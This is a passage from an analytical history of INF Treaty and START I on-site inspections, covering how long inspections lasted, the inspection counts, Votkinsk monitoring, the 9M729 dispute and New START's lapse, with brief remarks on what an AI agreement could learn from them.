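CargoScan was not ready until long after the first inspectors arrived at Votkinsk. Soviet engineers had to build a shelter and a rail spur for it, and Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents and operating procedures. The final component, the X-ray source, was installed in January 1990. American experts tested the system and declared it ready.

In late February, Soviet officials raised objections about radiation safety, the storage of the magnetic tapes and the procedures for joint operation. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American commander, answered that the treaty and the new memorandum already authorised the machine and set out how to use it, but the Soviets disagreed.

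On 1 March the Soviets announced that a railcar with a missile was leaving the plant. The American inspectors measured it by hand, confirmed that it held a missile and asked to X-ray it. The Soviets would not move the railcar to the X-ray machine, so both sides agreed to leave it in a building inside the American compound while their governments discussed the problem. The inspectors watched it for more than a week. On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that they were taking the railcar away and that others would follow without X-rays.

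Peterson declared that the Soviets had denied the United States a treaty right. He had photographs taken, and the Soviets let him use one of the eight yearly openings to look inside the canister. Two more railcars carrying missiles left later that day. The Americans inspected them by hand but could not X-ray them, according to Harahan.

James Baker, the American secretary of state, protested to Shevardnadze. Each government then sent a delegation to Votkinsk, where they spent five days on the technical problems. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine could measure. By the end of March, the Americans were X-raying railcars.

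Harahan, the American inspection agency's historian, explains the Soviet objections only briefly. At least some of them were probably practical, since technical changes resolved them. It is harder to tell whether the Soviets were also using them to delay a machine they disliked. Either way, three missiles left the plant without an X-ray, and the Americans looked inside only one of them.

The dispute also shows how much the inspecting side depended on the host to use a right it had won in the negotiations. The Americans had permission to X-ray railcars from the start, but they could not do it for almost 21 months after they began work. Until then they relied on outside measurements and the eight openings a year. The openings were a useful fallback in March 1990 because they needed no machine and no new agreement about procedure.

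### How many inspections took place

Published totals for the thirteen years of inspections differ widely. The best figures come from a speech Steiner gave at a ceremony in Moscow on 21 May 2001, in which he counted 540 inspections by the United States and 311 by the Soviet Union and its successors. The text of the speech is in *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001), issued by International Information Programs, a State Department office.

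Five days earlier, the State Department had issued a fact sheet listing 851 American inspections and 540 Soviet ones. Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001) repeated those figures and added them together. Military News Agency's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* (2001) reported a third set of figures from Russian officials, with 770 inspections by the United States and 440 by Russia.

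| Source | By the United States | By the Soviet Union and its successors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Information Programs (Steiner's speech) | 540 | 311 | 851 |
| State Department fact sheet | 851 | 540 | 1,391 |
| Disarmament Diplomacy | 851 | 540 | 1,391 |
| Military News Agency | 770 | 440 | 1,210 |

The first conflict almost certainly comes from a clerical error. Steiner's two figures add up to 851. Whoever prepared the fact sheet apparently listed this joint total as the American figure and the American figure as the Soviet one. The total of 1,391 therefore counts the American inspections twice.

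Earlier counts support this explanation. By late June 1989 the Soviets had made 97 inspections and the Americans 245, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). After the first year, the quotas left each side with 165 short-notice visits, and Harahan lists 24 more Soviet closeout inspections. If the Soviets had used all of these, they would have reached about 286. They would then have needed about 25 elimination inspections in the remaining two years of destruction to reach Steiner's figure of 311, but some 250 to reach 540, or more than ten a month at the four American elimination sites.

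The Russian figures are harder to explain. The news agency described all the inspections as visits to plants that had made the missiles, which cannot be right because short-notice inspections excluded missile factories. The Russian defence ministry may have counted something that Steiner left out, such as changes of staff at Votkinsk and Magna, but that is a guess. Harahan's history reports more than 850 inspections by the middle of 1992, which would leave almost none for the next nine years if Harahan counted the same things as Steiner. His figure and the Russian ones may rest on broader definitions of an inspection. Steiner's numbers are the safer choice because they fit the quotas and explain the mistake in the fact sheet.

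### How much of the later quota each side used

By June 1991, each side had used all 60 of its short-notice inspections for the first three years. Each could make up to 125 more by the end of May 2001. No official document gives a yearly count of these later inspections, but the overall totals allow an estimate.

By May 1991 the totals were 421 American inspections and 207 Soviet ones. These starting figures are less certain than Steiner's, because neither his speech nor the fact sheet includes them. They are consistent, though, with the American inspection agency's count of 452 American inspections, excluding portal monitoring, on a page hosted by FAS. The page has no clear date, but it was probably written after 1991 because it refers to the former Soviet Union.

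The 2001 totals are higher than the 1991 totals by 119 inspections for the United States and 104 for the other parties. If all of these were short-notice inspections, the United States used about 95 per cent of its later quota and the other parties about 83 per cent.

Both percentages are upper limits, because the differences include some closeout inspections. Each side declared its last sites closed in the spring of 1991, and the other side had sixty days to check them, so some visits took place in June, July and August. Harahan mentions only "a few" of these, but he counts them in his third-year totals of 47 American and 24 Soviet closeouts.

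Those totals also set a rough lower limit on the number of short-notice visits. If all 47 American closeouts took place in the summer of 1991, the United States would still have made 72 short-notice visits in the following ten years, or 58 per cent of its quota. Soviet inspectors had checked three of their 24 sites earlier in the year, so at most 21 could have remained for the summer, leaving 83 short-notice visits, or 66 per cent. The true figures are probably much closer to the upper limits, although these estimates depend on how complete the May 1991 counts were.

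Lajoie told a Latvian journalist at the end of 1988 that his inspectors would probably return to the empty bases, "but infrequently". Visits to any single base were indeed infrequent, but the two sides kept using most of the visits the treaty allowed long after the last declared missile had gone. They evidently still found the inspections worthwhile, or at least did not want to leave the right unused. The totals cannot show which motive mattered more, or whether visits became less thorough over time.

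### From one Soviet party to four successors

The inspection rights had almost ten years left when the Soviet Union began to collapse. On 19 August 1991, the first day of the attempted coup against Gorbachev, two American inspectors from Votkinsk were in Moscow to collect the mail. One of them, Gary Marino, later described tank after tank rolling towards the Kremlin. The pair went back out with a camera and saw Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, speak from the top of a tank. He shook hands with both of them as he left.

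The coup failed within days, and the Soviet Union ceased to exist in December. Harahan writes in the epilogue that short-notice inspections and portal monitoring "continued unimpeded" during those months. The change of government could easily have interrupted them, because the inspections needed Soviet aircraft, escorts and permissions at every step. The officials and officers who ran them apparently kept following the existing procedures.

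The United States told the twelve successor states that it considered all of them bound by the treaty. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined the United States in the Special Verification Commission, and American inspectors continued to visit all four. The other eight remained under the ban but took no active part in carrying out the treaty.

This arrangement worked because the four new governments accepted the Soviet Union's obligations. Each had reasons to do so, including good relations with Washington and a share in the right to inspect American sites. The treaty had no provision for the breakup of a party. If one of the four had refused to admit inspectors, the United States would have had to argue over whether the treaty bound that state before it could complain about the refusal.

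The twelve successor states also did not cover the whole of the former Soviet Union. The United States had never recognised the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states and did not treat them as successors. This left a declared site outside the successor states, a former cruise missile site at Jelgava, Latvia, where American inspectors had made their closeout visit in December 1988.

### Closing the inspections down

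Under the treaty, the thirteen years of inspections were due to end on 31 May 2001 without any further decision. Short-notice inspections could simply stop, but the posts at Votkinsk and Magna each had resident staff, buildings and equipment on the other side's territory.

On 14 December 2000, the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed an amendment to the 1989 memorandum at the commission's 26th session. FAS's *U.S.-Russia Sign Agreement To End Medium-Range Missile Inspections* describes it as a set of principles and procedures for completing the continuous monitoring, which would stop at midnight on the last day of the inspection period. The amendment left the length of that period unchanged and gave the parties five and a half months to prepare for an end date they had known since the treaty entered into force in June 1988.

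Both monitoring posts were still working that spring, with thirty people each. Monitoring could have ended early if neither side had assembled a lookalike missile for a year, but that rule had not closed the posts. The last full change of staff was due to finish on 4 May. The other parties made their final inspection in the United States in the week of 14 May. The Americans had already made their last visits to the other three states, and they had finished in Russia by the time Steiner spoke on 21 May.

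The Russian inspectors' rights at Magna ended at midnight on 31 May. The Americans at Votkinsk lost their INF rights at the same time but could stay at the plant under the START I treaty.

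## START I inspection rights, 1991 to 2009

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, now usually called START I, limited US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons: intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. Each side could keep up to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules, so START inspectors spent much of their time counting missiles that the host was allowed to keep.

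Under START, too, the parties could inspect each other for as long as the treaty was in force, with no separate time limit on inspections. The treaty was due to last fifteen years.

### Eight years after the final reductions

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START on 31 July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined through the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, and the treaty entered into force on 5 December 1994, according to Ivanova (2026). It expired on 5 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*.

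Article II gave the parties seven years from entry into force to reach the final limits, so the deadline was 5 December 2001. The preamble to New START, the successor treaty (text in Aspenia Online, 2010), states that the parties reached START's reduction levels but gives no date. Inspections continued for eight years after the deadline. A party that met the limits early remained open to inspection for somewhat more than eight years after its last cuts.

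These eight years are only loosely comparable to the INF Treaty's ten. Neither side had any declared INF missiles left in June 1991, but in December 2001 each still had thousands of strategic warheads and could still move, replace and modernise the missiles that carried them. Most START inspections after 2001 therefore served the same purpose as earlier ones, and only the visits to closed sites resembled the INF inspections of the 1990s.

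### The inspection types

Article XI provided for continuous monitoring and twelve types of inspection. Three of these were exhibitions, in which the host displayed weapons for the other side to examine. The American government's commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, explains the inspections' purposes and quotas. The US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* gives the notice periods.

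| Type (paragraph of Article XI) | Purpose | Quota or time limit | Notice before arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline data (2) | To check the opening figures | From 45 to 165 days after entry into force | 16 hours |
| Data update (3) | To check later figures | 15 a year, shared with suspect-site inspections; two a year at one site | 16 hours |
| New facility (4) | To check a site that opened later | Within 60 days of notice of the site | 16 hours |
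| Suspect-site (5) | To check that listed plants were not secretly assembling mobile missiles | Counted against the same 15 | 16 hours |
| Re-entry vehicle (6) | To check that a missile carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to it | 10 a year; two a year at one base | 16 hours |
| Post-exercise dispersal (7) | To account for mobile missiles after an exercise | Up to 40 per cent of the bases involved | 16 hours |
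| Conversion or elimination (8) | To check that the host had followed the agreed procedures | No annual quota | 72 hours, naming the site |
| Closeout (9) | To check that a closed site met the standards for elimination | Within 60 days of notice of the closure | 72 hours, naming the site |
| Formerly declared facility (10) | To check that a closed site still met those standards | 3 a year; two a year at one site | 16 hours |
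| Technical characteristics exhibition (11) | To confirm the dimensions of missiles and mobile launchers | Each type and variant | 72 hours, naming the site |
| Distinguishability exhibition (12) | To show how categories of bomber and cruise missile differed | One of each type, category and variant | 72 hours, naming the site |
| Baseline exhibition (13) | To check training bombers and bombers without a nuclear role | Each declared aircraft | 72 hours, naming the site |
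| Continuous monitoring (14) | To count mobile missiles leaving an assembly plant | No annual quota | 30 days for the first team, 7 days for replacements |

The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, START's counterpart to the INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission, could adjust these rules, which are described here as signed. A US Department of Defense list includes 55 of the commission's agreements, one of which changed the periods for baseline, data update and re-entry vehicle inspections.

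The three annual quotas add up to 28 inspections. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010) quotes General Nikolai Makarov, the chief of the Russian general staff, describing this as "no less than 28 inspections per year". But 28 was the maximum, and a party was not required to use its full quota or make any inspections at all.

START also allowed a party to suspend inspections, but not continuous monitoring, during an operational dispersal, when mobile missiles leave their bases for reasons other than an exercise. According to the American commentary, a gap in monitoring at the factory would have weakened confidence that the host was staying within its limit on spare mobile missiles. Inspections at a base could resume with a new count, but monitors at a factory could not have determined what had left while they were away.

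### Closeouts and return visits

START kept the INF Treaty's optional closeout inspections and their 60-day limit. The inspecting side had to name the site at least 72 hours before its team landed. The visit didn't need to be a surprise, because the host was inviting inspectors to confirm what it had just declared.

More than three years passed between START's signature and its entry into force, and a site that closed in that time would no longer have been listed in the data when inspections began. The treaty therefore allowed closeout inspections during the baseline period at sites that had existed at signature but had since closed. An AI agreement that took a long time to ratify would also need a way to inspect sites that closed before it entered into force.

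After a closeout inspection, or after the 60 days had passed without one, the site became open to formerly declared facility inspections, which checked that it still met the elimination standards. Each party could make three of these inspections a year, compared with fifteen and later ten under the INF Treaty. Over the eight years after the final reductions, each side could therefore make 24, out of the 224 inspections allowed under the three annual quotas. START's negotiators evidently wanted inspectors to spend most of their time on weapons still in service.

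The notice rules made the three visits more useful than one would expect from so few. START kept the INF timetable for short-notice visits, but the team now chose the type of inspection as well as the site, and it announced both together after landing. The same timetable applied to data update, suspect-site, re-entry vehicle and formerly declared facility inspections, so the host could not tell from the notice whether the team was going to a working missile base or a closed one.

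A host hiding something at a closed site therefore had to worry about most short-notice arrivals. If the inspecting side had used all three visits early, the host would have had no such worry for the rest of the year. Saving one visit would have been sensible, though the protocol did not require it.

Inspectors could return to an eliminated base until START I expired. That gave them thirteen years for a base eliminated in 1996, but only a month for one eliminated in November 2009. The INF Treaty mostly avoided this problem by requiring every site to close within the treaty's first three years. Under a treaty that sets a cap, sites may close at any time, so a single expiry date leaves those that close last with the shortest inspection period.

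### Suspect sites from an agreed list

START I allowed "suspect-site inspections" only at facilities that the two sides had agreed on in advance and listed in an annex to the treaty's data. According to the American commentary, the inspections were meant to confirm that nobody was secretly assembling mobile intercontinental missiles, or their first stages, at those facilities. As under the INF Treaty, neither side had a right to inspect an unlisted facility, even if it suspected cheating there.

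But these inspections did reach sites with no declared assembly of mobile missiles, including a former missile assembly plant. The INF Treaty's short-notice inspections could not, because the treaty exempted missile factories. Each suspect-site inspection also counted against the inspecting side's quota of fifteen data-update inspections, which gave that side a reason not to use the right casually.

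A site could move from one kind of inspection to another, as the missile plant at Pavlograd in Ukraine did in 1995. The plant had assembled the SS-24, an intercontinental missile, and American monitors began a permanent presence there in January. The United States and Ukraine agreed to end the monitoring on 31 May of that year, after which the plant was subject only to suspect-site inspections, made at short notice, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)* by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the Pentagon body that took over the On-Site Inspection Agency's work.

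The parties could also shorten the list. The commission's Agreement 51 removed a Russian facility at Bershet'.

### Votkinsk under two treaties

The United States began START monitoring at Votkinsk in January 1995, when its INF inspectors had already been at the plant for six and a half years. The INF inspectors needed to know whether a canister held a banned SS-20, while the START monitors needed to know how many permitted mobile missiles the plant was producing.

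This difference probably explains why START did not allow X-rays. Its monitors could measure vehicles leaving the plant, look inside any large enough to hold a mobile missile, and inspect each canister by eye. They also recorded the unique identifier inscribed on each SS-25 and newer SS-27. Inspectors at other sites could read the same identifiers during data updates and some other visits, so the United States could recognise a missile it had recorded at the gate. A disguised SS-20 might have been harder to spot without an X-ray, but it would still have counted towards Russia's totals as a mobile missile.

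By November 1998, INF and START monitoring had overlapped at the Votkinsk plant's gate for nearly four years, and the treaties' different rules on who paid for what complicated the bookkeeping. On 9 November, the parties resolved this in the commission's Agreement 43, which suspended most of START's accounting rules at Votkinsk and had the United States settle its bills under the INF arrangements. The agreement took effect together with an amendment to the INF memorandum and was to last until INF inspections at the plant ended. Its text is in a collection that opens with the US State Department's *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission Agreement Number 1*.

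INF inspection rights at Votkinsk expired on 31 May 2001, but American inspectors stayed on under START. The Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections*, a report on that month's closing ceremony, noted that Russia had not exercised its own option to monitor an American plant.

START gave Russia the right to set up a monitoring post at Promontory, Utah, where Thiokol did the final assembly of the Peacekeeper, an American intercontinental missile. The United States had never deployed the Peacekeeper on mobile launchers, but the treaty treated it as a mobile missile for monitoring. Russia's right ended on 27 April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that production had stopped, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

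None of these accounts explains why Russia did not use the right. Cost is a plausible reason, since START required the monitoring side to pay for almost all the services it received, whereas the host paid for ordinary inspections. Russia also had inspectors elsewhere in Utah, at Magna, until the end of May 2001, but they were monitoring a different plant under the INF Treaty.

For eight and a half years from June 2001, the United States could keep up to thirty monitors at a Russian missile plant, while Russia had none in the United States. The INF Treaty had avoided this imbalance by keeping both posts open as long as either side was assembling a lookalike missile. Under START, whether a post stayed open depended on the plant it monitored. Both sides had accepted the same rule, so the arrangement was formally fair despite the imbalance.

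### Closing the Votkinsk post

Shortly before START expired, the United States and Russia agreed on what would happen to the American compound. Their agreement, the commission's Agreement 56, became Annex 16 to the Inspection Protocol. An American diplomatic cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009) contains the text. The agreement is dated 20 October 2009, although the cable's summary gives 21 October. It left 46 days to carry it out, whereas the INF parties had given themselves five and a half months to end their monitoring.

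Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine did not sign the agreement on Annex 16 in Geneva. Under a rule the five parties had adopted in 1992, a state that received an agreement signed by others had 30 days to accept or object, and silence normally counted as consent. The United States and Russia agreed to observe Annex 16 in the meantime. Waiting for all five parties to sign could easily have used up the time left.

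Annex 16 required the monitoring team leader to hand over a final monthly report, signed by a Russian escort as well. The team then had to stop monitoring and leave Russia by the day START expired, or earlier if a new treaty replaced it. The team leader and the escort also drew up a list of everything in the compound, in three sections:

- **Property to remove.** The United States took this out of Russia by air or by truck. Russian escorts and technical experts could examine it during dismantling and packing, and American monitors could be present.
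- **Property to transfer.** Anything the Americans used but did not take home passed to Russia, in a condition that was safe and suitable for further use.
- **Buildings to return.** Russia got back five buildings that the Soviet Union had put up for the INF inspectors: the headquarters (named after Roosevelt), a warehouse, and the Washington, Jefferson and Lincoln buildings, where monitors lived and worked.

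Equipment under "dual key" control, meaning neither side could open it alone, had to go back to the United States unless the team leader and the escort agreed otherwise. The United States paid for the help it requested, such as lifting equipment and packing materials. Russia bore the costs of the property and buildings it received and could not tax their value.

Trucks carried the equipment through Belarus to Germany, and loaded vehicles had to leave Belarus by the expiry date. Annex 16 could not cover the drivers' return trips or the payments between the two governments after that date, because it remained in force only as long as START did. The parties therefore exchanged separate letters. One set kept the trucking arrangements in force until every vehicle had returned to Russia, and two others took effect when START ended and lasted until both governments had settled their accounts.

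These letters are a small example of obligations that outlived a missile treaty. The two governments were able to agree on such terms, and did so for trucks and invoices but not for inspections. Both sides had also expected the treaty's expiry for fifteen years, so the letters are weak evidence of what a state would accept after withdrawing.

### Disputes about weapons in service

The quotas give only an upper limit on the number of START inspections. From mid-1995 to the end of 2009, each side could have made roughly 400 data update, suspect-site, re-entry vehicle and formerly declared facility inspections. Baseline, closeout and elimination inspections were additional. It is plausible that both sides used their full quotas, since they made 16 and 17 inspections in New START's first eleven months, when the annual limit was 18 each.

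The best-documented disputes are American complaints about Russia. The State Department described three in a 2005 compliance report to Congress. The Heritage Foundation quotes that report in a paper arguing that New START's verification was too weak.

In one case, the United States said that Russia had stopped inspectors from measuring the launch canisters of SS-24s on rail launchers, although the launchers were inside an inspection site. A host could also cover a missile's re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads, to protect secrets about warhead design, but inspectors still had to be able to confirm that the missile carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to it. The State Department found that some Russian covers were too large for inspectors to confirm this.

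The most serious complaint was that Russia kept SS-25 road-mobile launchers outside their declared areas for long periods. START confined such launchers to restricted areas of at most five square kilometres, with no more than ten launchers in each, and the State Department judged Russia's practice a violation. Russia eventually agreed to inspections at the place where it had kept the launchers, including checks on warhead numbers.

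The paper argued a case and the report gave one government's judgement, so neither is a neutral account. Still, all three complaints involved weapons that Russia was allowed to have, and the disputes were about how closely inspectors could examine them and where Russia had to keep them. None was about a closed site, where inspectors had much less to argue about because the host had little left to protect.

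### A fixed period or a shared expiry date

| | INF Treaty | START I |
|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | A ban on two classes of missile | A limit on weapons that both sides kept |
| Length of the treaty | Unlimited | 15 years |
| Length of inspection rights | 13 years | The life of the treaty |
| Inspections after the final destruction or reductions | 10 years | 8 years, counted from the deadline |
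| Return visits to closed sites after that | 15 a year, then 10 | 3 a year |
| Position when inspections ended | The ban continued without inspections | The limits ended too |

START's design has a clear advantage in that the parties can check its limits on the ground for as long as the treaty lasts. This matters more for a cap than for a ban, because inspectors cannot tell whether one more missile exceeds a cap without a reliable count of the others. An AI agreement that limited the number of chips but left data centres running would share this advantage, since inspectors would always have chips to count.

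The drawback is that the limits and the inspections end on the same day. START allowed the parties to extend it for five years at a time, but only if they agreed, and in the treaty's last years they wanted to keep different parts of it. Russia wanted a new treaty limiting warheads and delivery vehicles, as the Congressional Research Service describes, while the Bush administration preferred to keep some of the monitoring without a formal treaty. Both governments saw value in continued inspections, but the inspections lapsed in December 2009 because a replacement treaty was not ready. Under the INF design, the ban would have continued after the inspections ended.

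Other agreements can also depend on an expiring inspection right. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited the United States and Russia to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each on 31 December 2012. It had no verification provisions, and the Bush administration argued that START's would be sufficient. But START was due to expire three years before that limit took effect. Even while START was in force, its inspections were poorly suited to verifying the limit, because the Moscow Treaty did not define the warheads it covered and START inspectors could not have confirmed either side's total.

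Neither treaty required a state that had withdrawn to accept inspections. START's Inspection Protocol obliged "each Party" to facilitate inspections by "the other Party", much as the INF Treaty had, and a state could leave START on six months' notice. No party did, and the treaty remained in force until its inspections ended on schedule.

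## What happened after the inspection rights ended, 2001 to 2026

The INF Treaty's ban and most of its other provisions continued after its inspection rights ended on 31 May 2001. According to FAS's copy of the text, each party still had to update its declared data every six months and give ten days' notice of certain research rocket launches. Each could monitor the other by satellite, and neither could use concealment that interfered with this monitoring. Either could also call a meeting of the Special Verification Commission.

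In practice the parties stopped using the commission. It had met 26 times by the spring of 2001, according to International Information Programs. Its last meeting before 2016 was in October 2003, according to a State Department report quoted in Ryan's *After the INF Treaty* (2017), an analysis of both sides' compliance. Much of the commission's work concerned inspection procedures, so it had less to do once the inspections ended. But it did not meet in the years when, according to the United States, Russia was developing and testing a banned missile.

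### How Russia allegedly tested the 9M729

The fullest American account of the 9M729, a Russian ground-launched cruise missile, is *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, a press statement from November 2018. American intelligence agencies believed that Russia had begun covert work on the missile probably by the mid-2000s. The Novator design bureau developed it. Russia began flight tests in the late 2000s and had completed them by 2015.

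The alleged method relied on an exception in Article VII of the treaty. A party could test a cruise missile at any range from a fixed launcher on land if it did not intend to base the missile on the ground. The launcher had to be used only for tests and look different from an operational one. According to Coats, Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The first flights could pass for tests of a naval missile, and the second for tests of a permitted short-range missile. Together, the tests let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Novator was also developing similar, permitted missiles and testing them at the same site, which helped disguise the 9M729 tests.

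According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the United States had identified suspicious activity by 2008, and the Obama administration began telling members of Congress in late 2011. American officials raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and made the accusation public in July 2014. By October 2016 they had reportedly concluded that Russia was building more missiles than a test programme needed. That December, Russia evidently moved one unit to an operational base and kept another at Kapustin Yar, the test range where a Soviet crew had blown up the last SS-20s.

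For years the public accusation was vague. The State Department gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, but did not name the missile in public until late 2017. Officials told Ryan that they were protecting their sources and methods. Russia did not acknowledge that the missile existed until the United States had published its designation.

### Denials, counter-charges and withdrawal

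Russia then described the 9M729 as an upgraded missile for the Iskander-M, a short-range system. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said in November 2018 that Russia had fired it to its maximum range at Kapustin Yar on 18 September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres.

The treaty, however, defined a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance to which a party had tested it, and a new cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover in its standard design before running out of fuel. A short flight therefore could not have settled the question, because a cruise missile that had never flown more than 480 kilometres could still be illegal if its tank held enough fuel to reach 500.

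Russia made its own accusations, objecting to American target rockets, as it had in the Hera dispute, and to American drones. Its most serious complaint was about the Mk-41, a launcher at an American missile defence site in Romania. The ship version can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, which the treaty would have banned on land because of their range. The United States replied that the land version could not fire them without changes, including to its software.

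Ryan concludes that Russia definitely broke the treaty if the press reports were accurate, but that the United States may have come so close to breaking it that the difference was negligible. His judgement of the United States seems too harsh because, by his own account, Russia had tested and deployed its missile, while the American capability was unintended and untested.

Russia and the United States each rejected an inspection of the 9M729 missile in the last months of the treaty. Russia said in December 2018 that it would not allow one (The Moscow Times, *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile*, 2018). At talks in Geneva on 15 January 2019, it reportedly offered to display the missile and demonstrate that the missile could not reach a banned range, if the United States would show that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded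 that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting infrastructure. Andrea Thompson, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, said that an inspection would not let the United States "confirm the distance that missile can travel".

Eight days later, Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists. It said the 9M729 was slightly longer than the 9M728, a similar permitted missile, because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. No American or NATO official attended.

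By then the INF Treaty had little chance of surviving. Donald Trump had announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave, citing the Russian violation and China's absence from the treaty. On 4 December his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

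### A moratorium without inspectors

In 2019 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would not deploy missiles of the ranges the INF Treaty had banned in any region until American ones appeared there. He invited the United States and its allies to do the same, but they refused, saying that Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, describes what followed. In October 2020 Putin proposed mutual inspections, in which Americans could check that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and Russians could inspect the missile defence launchers in Romania and Poland. The United States said that it was willing to discuss transparency measures, but it broke off the talks in response to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

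Russia ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025. Its foreign ministry cited American deployments of the Typhon, a ground-based launcher derived from the Mk-41, for exercises in the Philippines and Australia. Three days earlier, Putin had said that Russia was serially producing the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range ballistic missile.

In October 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had fired the 9M729 at his country 23 times since late August, according to The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025). Ukraine also reportedly recorded two launches in 2022. Ukraine is a party to the war, so its figures warrant some caution. If the 2022 launches took place, Russia was using the missile in combat while it still claimed to be observing the moratorium.

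### Would longer inspections have caught the missile?

The dates alone make it harder to blame the violation on the end of the inspections, even though Russia apparently began work on the 9M729 within a few years of the inspectors' departure. An inspection period of twenty years, instead of thirteen, would have expired in June 2008, at about the time the United States first noticed something suspicious. The period would have had to last more than 28 years to cover the reported deployment of December 2016.

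Suppose, then, that the rights had continued indefinitely on the same terms. Inspectors would still have been limited to the sites listed in 1987, in the data memorandum attached to the treaty. The list for the ballistic missiles is on a page hosted by FAS, and the one for cruise missiles and research launch sites is in the Federation of American Scientists' *IV. Shorter-Range Missiles, Launchers of Such Missiles and Support Equipment*. They compare with the places in the 9M729 story as follows:

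| Place | Connection with the 9M729 | Would continued INF rights have allowed visits? |
|---|---|---|
| Novator's buildings, Yekaterinburg | Home of the missile's designer | No. The site was not on the list, and missile factories were exempt anyway |
| Kalinin works' experimental plant, Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) | None established | Yes, as a former launcher factory |
| Former SS-20 test range and training centre, Kapustin Yar | In the same test area as the reported flights and one unit | Yes, within their declared boundaries |
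| Research launch site, Kapustin Yar | None established | No. The treaty exempted such sites |
| Votkinsk missile plant | None established | Only at the gate, where monitors checked for ballistic missiles |
| Operational base used from December 2016 | Home of one unit | Only if it was a former INF base |

The factory is the weakest part of the case for longer inspections. Coats named the design bureau, Novator, but not the plant that built the missile. Molfar, a group of open-source investigators, places Novator's main buildings on Cosmonauts Avenue in Yekaterinburg. The Soviet Union listed one plant in the same city, which made launchers for the SSC-X-4, an earlier ground-launched cruise missile, but it listed no factory for the missile itself. Inspectors could have gone back to the launcher plant, but there is no good public evidence that Russia built the 9M729 or its launcher there.

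Kapustin Yar is more promising because its old test range was on the list, but a listed site had fixed boundaries. Slides at the Russian briefing in January 2019 placed the test site at about 48.77 degrees north, some 17 kilometres north of the centre of the listed SS-20 range. Unless the declared boundary reached that far, inspectors could have visited Kapustin Yar every year without any right to see the launcher.

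Even so, continued visits would arguably have helped. Russia could not have known exactly when a team might arrive in the area, so it would have had to keep the missiles and their mobile launchers out of every listed site there. It might have moved the programme somewhere without a range full of similar permitted missiles, and so lost the cover that Coats described. Inspectors could have recorded anything odd in a report signed by both team leaders. The United States could have used such a report openly, unlike much of its own evidence, which it kept secret to protect its sources. Continued inspections would also have given the commission a reason to keep meeting.

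However, the United States found the missile without inspectors, years before Russia deployed it. It struggled to get Russia to admit the violation and reverse it. The United States could have called a meeting of the commission at any time but did not do so until 2016. The two sides met that November and again in December 2017 but made no progress. Trump's complaint about China was also unrelated to anything inspectors might have found in Russia.

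An ordinary site visit also would not have shown how far the missile could fly. Inspectors who found the fixed launcher would have seen equipment that the treaty allowed, and Russia could have told them that the missile was for ships. Thompson's objection to an inspection is somewhat convincing here, because a static display does not measure a flight, but it is less convincing against a proper technical examination. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that the commission work out how Russia could let American experts examine the size of the missile's fuel tank while protecting details unrelated to range. The tank's size would have been relevant evidence because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range by its fuel, though the two sides might still have disagreed about the engine's efficiency.

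A longer inspection period under the INF rules would probably not have caught the 9M729, and it might have deterred Russia only a little. A right to examine new types of missile would have been more useful than more years of visits to old bases. START I provided this right through its technical characteristics exhibitions, but the INF Treaty had no equivalent for missiles that appeared after 1987.

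### New START: inspections that stopped and never resumed

New START, the successor to START I, lost its inspections in a different way. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the treaty in 2010, limiting each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In 2021, the parties extended it for five years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Neither side therefore inspected the other during the five-year extension.

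In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Russia could not allow American inspections of its nuclear sites because of the conduct of the United States and its NATO allies. Russia did not withdraw, so the treaty stayed in force for three more years while Russia refused to allow inspections.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The previous autumn, Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called the idea "good" but never formally replied, according to *Reuters* (2026), a summary of the news agency's reporting by the Bulgarian outlet Fakti.bg. The offer, as reported, covered only the limits and would not have brought inspectors back.

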